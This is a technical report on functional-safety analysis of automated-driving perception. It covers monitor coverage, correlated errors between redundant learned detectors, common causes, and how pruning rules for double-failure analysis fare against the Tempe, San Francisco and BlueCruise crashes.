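The safety guarantee covers only a missed obstacle with correct lane estimates. The paper excludes the double error, a missed obstacle with incorrect lane estimates, from the guarantee for both safety-layer designs and describes the added risk as marginal. The lane estimates add a risk of f₂f₃(1 − f₁), which is small only if missed obstacles rarely matter or lane errors rarely corrupt the safety layer. In the example, the lane estimates make an unsafe outcome five times as likely.

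The analysis implies that the safety layer must not use any learned output that the neural obstacle detector also depends on, such as the output of a shared preprocessing step. Otherwise, one error in that output could disable both.

In simulation, the neural system alone hit an undetected obstacle in its lane in all ten runs, and both versions of the safety layer prevented every collision. With an obstacle in the next lane, the lane estimates raised the share of completed routes from 10 to 70 per cent. But the evaluation assumed correct lane estimates, so it did not test the double error.

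### Where a monitor's mistakes belong

A monitor can miss a detector's error without being broken. Such a miss counts against its diagnostic coverage, the share of errors that a working monitor catches, and not toward its hardware failure rate.

Counting a monitor's hardware failures but not the errors it fails to catch can greatly underestimate the risk. Suppose the camera detector misses one pedestrian in 100 and a learned monitor catches 80 per cent of those misses. One pedestrian in 500 then gets past both. If the analyst instead assumes full coverage and counts only failures of the monitor's chip, at 100 FIT with repair after 20 hours, the estimate is one pedestrian in 50 million, which is 100,000 times too low.

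The coverage figure also has to be measured on the detector's real errors. A monitor may flag 80 per cent of unusual images but a far smaller share of the detector's errors, because a detector can also fail on images that look normal. For example, a detector may miss a wheelchair user on a sunny street. The wheelchair user has much the same colours as any other pedestrian, so a monitor that compares colours would probably not flag the image.

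A monitor's decline after release can be a latent fault. In a simple case, the program hangs while its output is still "no problem". Engineers can detect this by feeding the monitor a known bad image at every startup.

Gradual decline is harder to find. Suppose engineers update the camera detector but not the monitor, and the new version makes different errors. If coverage falls from 80 to 50 per cent while the miss rate stays the same, unflagged misses rise from two to five per 1,000 pedestrians. Nobody in the car can notice the drop in coverage, and it does harm only when the detector also makes an error. The monitor would probably pass its start-up test, because it still catches obvious cases.

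Finding such a decline requires data from many cars. The draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on collecting field data and another on retraining and redeploying the AI. The detection interval is then the time between reviews of the data, which could easily be months instead of one drive. Even this decline doesn't fit the latent-fault metric, because the update reduces coverage in every car that receives it, which can't be expressed as an hourly rate.

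### The third edition of ISO 26262

The next edition seems unlikely to bring learned errors into the hardware metrics. The drafts of Part 5, Part 8 and Part 10 (the guidelines) still exclude nominal performance from their scope. ISO opened the ballot on Part 5 in October 2026, and it should end around 6 January 2027. ISO is holding ballots on the other two parts at the same time.

The publication date of the new edition of ISO 26262 is uncertain. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted a release no earlier than 2027. *Automotive Standards Update* (July 2026), from the training company Omnex, gives the second quarter of 2028. However, Omnex expected the draft standard only in late 2027, about a year after the ballots actually began, so publication could come sooner. The new edition will exempt systems already under development when it appears, so a braking system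 now in design would probably stay under the 2018 rules.

Omnex lists the validation of machine learning, including drift, among the gaps the committees still have to address. Rules on combined learned errors may be more likely to appear in a separate series of standards. In March 2026 ISO registered a proposal for ISO 8800-2, part of a series on unsafe vehicle behaviour "due to AI errors". It would set general requirements for any type of AI and leave specific methods, such as machine learning, to later parts.

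## Are the errors of redundant learned components independent?

The errors of redundant learned components are probably not independent, and an analyst who assumes they are can dismiss a dangerous pair of failures as too rare. In the running example, each detector misses one pedestrian in 100, and multiplying the two rates gives one joint miss in 10,000. That result is correct only if a miss by one detector does not change the probability of a miss by the other.

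### The probability that both fail

Suppose each detector misses a pedestrian with probability *p*. Let one variable equal 1 when the camera misses and 0 otherwise, and let another do the same for the radar. Their correlation *r* is the covariance, P(both) − p², divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which is p(1 − p). Rearranging gives:

**P(both) = p² + r × p(1 − p)**

For detectors that each miss one pedestrian in 10,000:

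| Correlation | Probability that both miss | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | – |
| 0.0001 | 2 in 100 million | 2 times |
| 0.01 | about 1 in a million | 100 times |
| 0.6 | about 6 in 100,000 | 6,000 times |

An analyst with a cut-off of one in ten million would discard the pair in the first two rows and keep it in the others. A correlation of only *p* doubles the joint probability.

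When failures are rare, the correlation *r* is close to the probability that the radar misses a pedestrian whom the camera has missed. At a correlation of 0.6, the radar misses about 60 per cent of the pedestrians that the camera misses.

The coefficient is harder to interpret if the detectors have different miss rates. If the camera misses one pedestrian in 100 and the radar one in 1,000, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.31. It reaches that value when the camera also misses every pedestrian the radar misses, so adding the camera to the radar detects no additional pedestrians.

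### Why different sensors might err separately

Independent errors would make testing practical. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, aim for at most one dangerous sensing mistake in a billion hours of driving. Testing a complete system to that level would take more than a billion hours. They propose building three subsystems on different technologies and letting them vote on whether a situation is dangerous. The car then makes a dangerous mistake only if at least two subsystems make the same kind of mistake at once.

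Their argument does not need complete independence. They call two errors "one side c-approximate independent" if:

**P(both) ≤ c × P(first) × P(second)**

Independent errors satisfy this with c = 1, and c = 10 allows joint errors up to ten times as often as chance would produce them. The condition is one-sided because errors that coincide less often than chance do no harm. Three subsystems form three pairs, so the probability of a joint miss is at most 3cp². The same limit applies to ghosts, so the total is at most 6cp². With c = 1 and one error per 100,000 hours in each subsystem, this limit is 0.6 per billion hours. Engineers could then test each subsystem on roughly 100,000 hours of recordings.

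The reasons for expecting a small *c* are physical. Radar works well in bad weather, when cameras do not, but it can be misled by irrelevant metal objects that do not mislead cameras. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report ghosts, caused by reflections off particles in the air. Since they count misses and ghosts separately, these errors would not coincide. They add that a lidar affected by fog would make the car drive slowly, so even a needless emergency stop would not be dangerous.

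The case for independent errors is fairly convincing for a camera and a radar, but less so for a camera and a lidar. Fog impairs cameras. According to the taxonomy of sensor faults by Possenti and colleagues, it also weakens laser pulses and shortens the lidar's range, so both sensors could miss the same distant pedestrian.

The argument also requires the subsystems' errors to be almost uncorrelated. If each subsystem makes one error per 100,000 hours, the correlation can be at most about 0.000007 to meet the target. A correlation of 0.6 would make *c* about 60,000 and raise the limit on dangerous mistakes to about one per 28,000 hours.

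### How often do separately trained networks make the same mistakes?

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured whether the errors of redundant networks are independent, in a paper on whether redundancy makes automated driving easier to test. They used two standard collections of small images, EMNIST (handwritten letters) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). They trained pairs of networks with the same or separate training images, the same or different numbers of layers, and the same or different methods of setting the starting weights.

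| | Letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of errors, same training images | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Correlation of errors, separate training images | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Average accuracy, same training images | 91% | 72% |
| Average accuracy, separate training images | 90% | 66% |

Only the choice of training images made much difference. When the two networks differed in all three respects, the correlation was still 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. By the formula, the two letter networks misread the same letter about 6.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.1 per cent if their errors were independent.

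The researchers then tried to reduce the correlation by penalising one network during training for repeating the other's mistakes. The strongest penalty brought the correlation on letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91 per cent to roughly 72. A mild penalty, which left the correlation at around 0.5, raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point from 93.5 per cent.

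Adding more networks helped much less than it would have if their errors had been independent. Five ordinarily trained networks were all wrong on about 4 per cent of the letters, compared with about two letters in a million expected under independence.

In another test, five networks each received a different view of a three-dimensional digit, to roughly imitate different sensors. The correlation was only about 0.25 without any penalty, but all five networks were wrong on about 3 per cent of digits, compared with the 0.1 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

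Gottschalk and colleagues present these results as preliminary and say that they do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar. The images in the main tests were at most 32 pixels square, and the networks were wrong on 9 to 34 per cent of them. A usable pedestrian detector has to be far better, and it is unclear how to extrapolate to one. The pair of letter networks has a correlation of 0.58, but in the terms of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues its *c* is only 6. For detectors that miss one pedestrian in 10,000, the two figures lead to very different conclusions:

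- If *c* stays at 6, both detectors miss about 6 pedestrians in 100 million, and the Mobileye approach needs only about 2.4 times as much test data.
- If the correlation stays at 0.58, both miss about 6 in 100,000, and the approach fails.

One result favours the second reading. The researchers sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the networks were. The correlation was between 0.23 and 0.45 in the most uncertain group and 0.99 or higher in the most confident group, where errors are presumably rarest. Wrong labels could explain some of this, because two networks that both read a mislabelled letter correctly would both be counted as wrong. Still, there is no sign here that correlation fades as errors become rarer.

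### Measurements on newer models

*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) compared a wider range of methods. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the errors of two convolutional networks were strongly correlated, but only weakly correlated with those of decision-tree models and other methods. Gottschalk and colleagues found that a network's design hardly mattered, but the only change they tested was an added layer. Using a completely different method may reduce the correlation between errors more than varying the same one.

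Li and colleagues also fine-tuned eight language models with up to 8 billion parameters to classify financial news. Correlations were more widespread among these models than among the image classifiers, which they attribute to the language models' shared transformer design. They expect correlations to grow as more developers build on the same pretrained models and public datasets. If they are right, a camera detector and a radar detector fine-tuned from one pretrained network would be more likely to fail together than two trained from scratch.

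Models with overlapping inputs can also make correlated errors. Li and colleagues built eight models of house prices, each lacking a different input, and their errors were still moderately to strongly correlated. Sensors that record partly different things could likewise share many errors.

These figures can't be used directly in the formula. For classifiers, the researchers used a different measure of association, φK, and they did not try to make the models accurate. The image classifiers had only 2,000 training images and 500 test images.

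Wan and Wang's tests of vision-language models also suggest that models share weaknesses. Choosing combinations of damage that had broken other models exposed more of a model's vulnerable questions than the other ways of choosing tests did.

### The data needed to show independence

Measuring the correlation takes about as much testing as measuring the joint failure rate directly. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and the team wants to show that they both miss the same pedestrian less than once in 100 million. The radar may miss at most one in 10,000 of the pedestrians the camera misses. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 camera misses, all caught by the radar. Collecting that many takes about 300 million pedestrians, the same number needed to test the two detectors together.

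Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the confidence interval for a correlation. They also estimate that, in their most favourable case, proving that a complete perception system is much safer than a human driver takes 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to about 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between them raises it to about 37 billion.

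*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that supported the approval of BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper gives an example in which small samples hide dependence between errors. A car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. If their errors are independent, the estimated probability that the vote fails is about 1.1 in 100,000. A direct test of the whole system would need about 100,000 encounters to support that figure.

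If the errors of the second and third sensors had a correlation of 0.1, the vote would fail about 25 times in 100,000, or about 23 times as often as if the errors were independent. Yet the 1,000 encounters would probably contain no joint misses, so they could not show that the assumption of independence was wrong. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for this first analysis and model the dependence later.

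A smaller test can still limit the estimate of how often both sensors miss. If the radar catches all 300 pedestrians in a sample that the camera missed, it probably misses no more than about 1 per cent of such cases. If the camera misses one pedestrian in 10,000, both sensors then miss at most about one in a million. This is 100 times the figure if their errors were independent, but it rests on evidence. Staged encounters could supply the camera misses more quickly, provided they resemble encounters on real roads.

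### Causes that reach both sensors

ISO 26262 requires an analysis of dependent hardware failures, such as those caused by a fuse that both detectors share. With learned perception, both detectors can also fail together when no part is broken. Werling and colleagues give the example of a stationary object, which radar and lidar software can both have trouble telling apart from the background. Both may then miss the object, even though the sensors work on different principles.

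Shared causes can also link perception to other parts of the car. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and makes the road slippery, so late detections tend to coincide with long stopping distances. Similarly, if a car starts to lose steering control on ice and brakes to a stop as a backup, the same ice may prevent it from stopping in time.

The example design in the BMW framework trains its camera, lidar and radar networks on separate datasets to make simultaneous failures less likely. The image experiments support this choice, but using separate datasets removed only a small part of the correlation in those experiments.

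Possenti and colleagues say independence is a reasonable assumption for some isolated conditions. Direct sunlight can blind a camera, for example, while the radar keeps measuring distances. They identify three kinds of fault that can defeat sensor fusion:

- **Software faults** freeze or delay the data before fusion takes place.
- **Calibration faults** shift the position that a sensor reports for every object, while the sensor itself still appears healthy.
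- **Synergistic faults** arise when two causes interact, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture, which then condenses and scatters the light.

The braking system avoids some of these problems because its fusion unit acts on either detector's report and does not need to match the two reports. But if a workshop calibrated both sensors against the same crooked target, both detectors could place a pedestrian beside the road instead of in front of the car. The detectors would agree, the monitor would detect no fault, and the car would not brake.

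Synergistic faults are the least certain of the three. Possenti and colleagues derived them by combining single faults from the other categories, so their list contains possible faults rather than observed ones. They are concerned that the symptoms can look like ordinary variation in a scene, and that fault detectors designed for single faults may miss them.

Finding shared influences may take experiments that vary several conditions at once. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data on how far away a sensor detects a vehicle that partly blocks the lane. In 100 runs that changed one condition at a time, the other vehicle's angle seemed to have no effect. A set of 96 runs covering all 16 combinations of four conditions showed that the angle mattered, but only when the approaching car was travelling fast. The first runs had tested the angle only at low speed. The framework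 also keeps weak influences in the model if they affect several sensors, since even a small shared effect can undermine redundancy.

### Separating the analysis by weather

Some of the dependence comes from averaging over different conditions. Suppose the two braking detectors are independent in any given weather, but both do worse in heavy rain at night:

| Condition | Share of encounters | Each detector misses | Both miss |
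|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain at night | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| All others | 95% | 0.5% | 0.0025% |
| Average | – | about 1% | about 0.05% |

Multiplying the average miss rates gives one joint miss in about 10,500 encounters. The correct figure is one in about 1,900, and 95 per cent of the joint misses occur on rainy nights. The errors have a correlation of about 0.04 over all encounters but zero within each condition, so an analyst who calculates each condition separately gets the right answer.

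Separating the conditions is unlikely to remove all the dependence, because two rainy nights can still differ in how hard it rains or what the pedestrian is wearing. If the detectors' errors have a correlation of 0.3 within the rainy encounters, the two detectors miss the same pedestrian in 3.7 per cent of those encounters instead of 1 per cent. The overall rate of double misses rises to about one in 530.

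The image experiments suggest that some correlation is likely to remain, because the networks' errors were still correlated within every group of similarly uncertain images. However, uncertainty is only a proxy for difficulty, and real weather categories might account for more or less of the correlation. Werling and colleagues estimate each sensor's performance separately for each hazardous scenario, but call this only a first step in modelling dependence.

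### Giving a common cause its own row

An analyst can enter a common cause in the matrix as if it were a single failure mode, and trace what it does to every component at once. For the braking system, some of these rows might be:

| Common cause | Camera detector | Radar detector | Rest of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | Less contrast, drops on the windscreen | Weaker signal through the wet cover | Longer stopping distance |
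| Slush over the front of the car | Blind patches | Weaker signal | No effect |
| Fault in a clock that both detectors use | Reports carry the wrong time | Reports carry the wrong time | Fusion unit may reject both as out of date |
| No wheelchair users in either training set | Misses them | Misses them | No effect |

The condition in the rain row can cause the same collision as late fusion combined with weak brakes. Suppose that, in the earlier scene, rain delays both detectors' reports by 0.4 seconds and reduces braking from 8 to 5 m/s². The car then hits the pedestrian at about 20 km/h, although no component has broken. Multiplying the probabilities of a late report and weak braking would badly underestimate how often this happens, because the same rain causes both.

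The probability of a joint miss then has two parts:

**P(both) = P(cause) × P(both, given the cause) + P(no cause) × P(both, given no cause)**

With several causes, the analyst adds a term for each, counting an encounter only once when causes overlap. Without data on how the detectors behave under a cause, the cautious assumption is that whenever the more reliable detector misses, the other does too.

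The taxonomy by Possenti and colleagues is a useful source of rows, but the analyst first has to identify which of its faults can strike several sensors at once. It marks a fault as affecting all sensors if each kind of sensor can suffer it, even if no single event would affect them all. Rain reaches the camera and the radar together, whereas water leaking into a housing usually damages one sensor. Faulty timestamps are a common cause only if the sensors share a clock or software.

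If the matrix already has separate cells for wet weather, the analyst can enter the detectors' wet-weather miss rates there instead of adding a row for rain. The analyst can then reserve extra rows for causes that the matrix's conditions don't cover, such as the shared clock.

Ten common causes add only ten single effects to trace in each operating condition. Pairing them with each other and with the braking system's 60 failure modes would add 645 pairs to the existing 1,770. The most useful of these new pairs combine a cause with existing damage, such as condensation with a cracked lens, because synergistic faults would appear there.

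## Would a pruned analysis have caught real combined failures?

In each of two well-documented crashes between an automated car and a pedestrian, two errors that looked manageable separately were enough to cause the harm. An analysis limited to pairs could have caught both combinations, but several pruning rules would have removed them. A list of broken parts would have omitted them, because investigators found no hardware fault that contributed to either crash.

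### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the sequence of events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

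| Seconds before impact | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trip | Volvo's own emergency braking is off because Uber's system is driving | Design choice |
| 6 | The operator looks down towards a phone | Human failure |
| 5.6 | The radar detects the pedestrian but classifies them as a vehicle | Perception error |
| 5.2 to 1.2 | The classification keeps changing between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Perception error |
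| 5.2 to 1.2 | Each change discards the record of the pedestrian's movement, so the predicted path is wrong | Design choice |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Design choice |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans only a gradual slowdown | Design choice |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 63 km/h | – |

The design choices worked as specified. Uber added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Volvo's braking was switched off partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. These choices determine what goes in the cells of a matrix, but they are not failure modes, so they don't need rows.

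That leaves two rows and one cell:

| Failures present | Uber's design | Same car with Volvo's braking on |
|---|---|---|
| Classification keeps changing | An attentive operator probably avoids the crash or softens it | The same, with automatic braking as a further backup |
| Operator looks down | The car responds to hazards it predicts correctly | The same |
| Both | Fatal collision | No collision in 17 of 20 simulated variations, and under 16 km/h in the other three |

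Two failures were therefore enough in the car as built. With Volvo's braking on, a serious collision would probably have required a third failure, although Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors. An analyst who entered the disabled braking as a failure would have counted three, and an analysis limited to two failures would have excluded the combination. But the braking was off whenever Uber's system drove, so the analyst should have included that in the description of the car instead of counting it as a failure.

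The operator's failure was also common. The NTSB found that the operator looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. An analyst who assumed that operators look away 0.1 per cent of the time would have underestimated the probability of the double failure by a factor of 340.

The braking limits mattered too. Uber's system could brake at no more than 7 m/s², while the car and road allowed about 9. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking at about 9 m/s² from that instant would have stopped it in about 21 metres, though real brakes take a moment to reach full force.

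### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian, stopped, then moved off again and dragged them about 6 metres. Cruise (2024) published a root-cause analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
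| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian; the robotaxi's software had not considered that those two might collide | Outside event and design limitation |
| −1.9 to −0.3 | The robotaxi's tracking of the pedestrian becomes intermittent | Perception error |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian lands in the robotaxi's lane | Outside event |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer | – |
| 0 | It hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h, but the system records a side impact instead of a frontal one | Perception error |
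| 1.83 | After a brief stop, it moves off to pull over, because the map has the edge of the outermost lane wrong | Map error and design choice |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop | Safety mechanism |

The dragging fits a double-failure matrix very well. After a frontal impact, the design called for an emergency stop. After a side impact, it called for a stop in the outermost lane, and the robotaxi was already there. Exponent's account therefore implies the following effects:

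| Failures present | What the robotaxi does after stopping |
|---|---|
| Impact recorded on the wrong side | Stays where it is, because it is already in the outermost lane |
| Lane edge wrong in the map | Stays where it is, because a frontal impact triggers an emergency stop |
| Both | Moves off and drags the pedestrian |

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that map errors are inevitable and that the system has to cope with them. On that view, the wrong lane edge is closer to an operating condition than a failure, and one failure was enough to cause the crash. This is a reasonable way to design a car, but the analyst still has to examine the same combination, because calling the map error a condition only moves it from a row of the matrix to the list of operating conditions.

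The first impact is less clearly a combined failure. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided contact only by requesting braking at least 0.78 seconds beforehand, which is when the pedestrian landed in its lane, and concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable. Koopman points out that the robotaxi had already tracked the pedestrian stopping in traffic and the Nissan hitting them, and could have treated either as a warning. If so, failing to predict the danger was a single weakness that an ordinary FMEA should have covered.

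### Hands-free driving, 2024

NTSB's more recent *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* describes two 2024 crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed but leaves the driver responsible for detecting hazards. CNN (2026) reported that in both crashes neither the driver nor the automation braked or steered away, and that the driver-monitoring systems missed glances away from the road.

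The NTSB attributed the Philadelphia crash to an impaired and probably distracted driver who relied too much on the automation. The car was also travelling about 43 km/h over the speed limit in a work zone, which Ford's design allowed.

Suppose the matrix has rows for "automation does not brake for a stationary vehicle" and "driver not watching", and their shared cell shows a high-speed collision. Those two failures were enough to cause the crash if the driver was too impaired to respond to a warning. If a timely warning would have made the driver look up, the crash also required a third failure, because the driver monitoring didn't detect the driver looking away. It is also debatable whether the automation's row describes a failure, since a system that leaves hazards to the driver may meet its specification without braking.

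### Applying the pruning rules

| Pruning rule | Tempe: changing classification and distracted operator | San Francisco: misplaced impact and wrong lane edge |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at two failures | Keeps the pair | Keeps the pair |
| Keep only hardware faults | Removes it | Removes it |
| Keep only failures that are severe alone | Removes it | Removes it |
| Keep only a function and its monitor | Keeps it if the operator counts as a monitor | Removes it, because neither checks the other |
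| Keep only failures that begin within seconds of each other | Keeps it | Removes it, because the map was already wrong |
| Analyse only normal driving | Keeps it | Removes it, because the pair matters only after a collision |

ISO 26262 counts only technical measures as safety mechanisms, so a team using its definition would leave out the human operator, whom Uber's design relied on in an emergency.

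Grouping failure modes could also have hidden the San Francisco pair. Exponent found that the error in the pedestrian's position contributed to the dragging, but the intermittent classification did not, because after a collision the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian. An analyst who put both errors in a "flawed report" group and tested only a wrong classification would have missed the pair.

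For the BlueCruise crashes, the most worrying pruning rule is the limit of two failures per combination. It would keep the automation and driver failures but could drop the monitoring failure, the one Ford could most directly fix.

### The advantage of knowing the answer

An accident's matrix cell is easy to find once the accident has happened. The rows for each crash come from its investigation. An analyst working beforehand would have faced hundreds or thousands of pairs and might not have thought of the failure "impact recorded on the wrong side". Road testing would not necessarily have helped either, since Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash.

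It is fairer to check whether a rule that already existed would have led analysts to the Tempe cell. The 1980 US military standard calls for examining a backup under the conditions that make it necessary. Uber's operator was the main countermeasure in an emergency, so an analyst following the standard would have assumed an emergency and asked what happens if the operator is looking away, which leads directly to that cell.

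The same rule would have helped much less in the San Francisco case, because the map was not a backup for the collision detector. Tracing signals forward to the point where they are combined would have worked better. The choice between staying put and pulling over depended on where the impact was and whether the car was already in the outermost lane, so an analyst could have tested what happens when both inputs are wrong.

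Accident reports are also a one-sided sample, because they can show that a rule removed a dangerous pair but contain none of the harmless pairs it removed correctly. Two or three crashes therefore can't show how reliable a rule is overall.

An open investigation would make a better test. According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), US regulators are examining whether Waymo's software fix worked, after reports that its robotaxis were still illegally passing stopped school buses. Analysts could now list their failure modes and the pairs they would discard, then compare the list with the investigation's findings.

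### A model in which double failures hardly matter

Crash reports don't show how much double failures add to the total risk. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) estimates this with a probabilistic model. The car moves among eight states: fast or slow, at an intersection or between intersections, and braking for a hazard or not. Most of the transition rates come from recordings of human drivers. When a hazard appears, the perception system may overlook it at first, and the driving policy, which decides how the car responds, may also fail.

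The fifth of their studies combines the two kinds of failure in ten experiments. It varies three quantities:

- *q*, the probability that perception overlooks a hazard at first, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴
- *T*, the policy's failure rate after timely detection, either 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵
- *L*, the policy's failure rate after late detection, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³

The accident probabilities fell into two groups, one for each value of *T*. Within a group, raising *L* a hundredfold made almost no difference. Popov and colleagues explain that a late detection can do harm only if perception and policy both fail on the same hazard, which is much rarer than a policy failure after correct detection. They add that this depends on the chosen parameters.

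A rough calculation shows how much it depends on them. If the car is exposed for about as long after a late detection as after a timely one:

**accidents from double failures / accidents from policy failures alone ≈ q × L / T**

| How often perception overlooks a hazard | L | T | Double failures compared with policy failures alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the highest value in the study) | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 1% |
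| 1 in 530 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 19% |
| 1 in 530 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 189% |
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 100% |

The 1 in 530 figure is the braking system's joint miss rate in the earlier example with heavy rain, and 1 in 100 is each detector's individual miss rate. Popov and colleagues themselves describe perception failure probabilities of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴ as "likely very optimistic".

The model's definition of a single failure matters even more, because its driving policy includes both the planning software and the safety monitors. If the planner makes a dangerous choice and the monitor fails to stop it, the model counts one policy failure, although this is the standard example of a pair that analysts should examine under ISO 26262. The "single" failures that dominate the results could therefore be mostly double failures. The model also treats perception as a single block, so it can't show how often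 two sensors fail together.

The study gives reasonable support for working on the driving policy before the pairs of perception and policy failures, provided the real system's error rates are like those in the model. It does not support deleting pairs of sensors, or pairs of a function and its monitor, from the analysis.

### Measuring pairs against single faults

Better evidence would come from injecting two faults together and comparing the result with the effect of each fault alone, as Wan and Wang did for questions about images.

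For driving, the junction simulations by Nascimento and colleagues provide the single-fault half of the comparison. They include 9,661 runs with one type of error configured in each and 8,695 with none. In the runs without injected errors, the car's closest distance to another vehicle averaged 8.62 metres.

| Injected error | Collision odds relative to normal runs | Average loss of distance |
|---|---|---|
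| Vehicle missed | 5.20 | 1.42 m |
| Blind region | 4.92 | 1.85 m |
| Scene turned | 2.52 | 1.72 m |
| Vehicle that is not there | 2.23 | 1.60 m |
| Information late | 1.81 | 1.11 m |
| Distances wrong by a fixed proportion | 1.46 (no significant change) | 1.52 m |

The last row shows the risk of pruning by single effects. Wrong distances reduced the safety margin more than missed vehicles did, which makes them an obvious candidate for pairing with another error that reduces the same margin. But an analyst might drop them because they did not significantly increase collisions.

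A second error can also make a collision less likely. When the missed or falsely detected vehicle was third in the line of crossing traffic, the odds of a collision fell to about a quarter of normal. The researchers think this result depends on the layout of the scenario. An experiment on pairs of errors should therefore look for errors that offset each other as well as those that add up.

Such an experiment seems feasible. The published regression implies that about 1.3 per cent of the normal runs ended in a collision. If the odds ratios multiplied, a missed vehicle combined with late information would raise this to about 11 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the missed vehicle alone. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 600 runs of each case. The six error types form 15 pairs, so 600 runs per pair would total 9,000, slightly fewer than the researchers ran for single errors.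 Pairs with weaker effects would need more runs, and so would showing that two errors do more harm together than their separate odds ratios predict.
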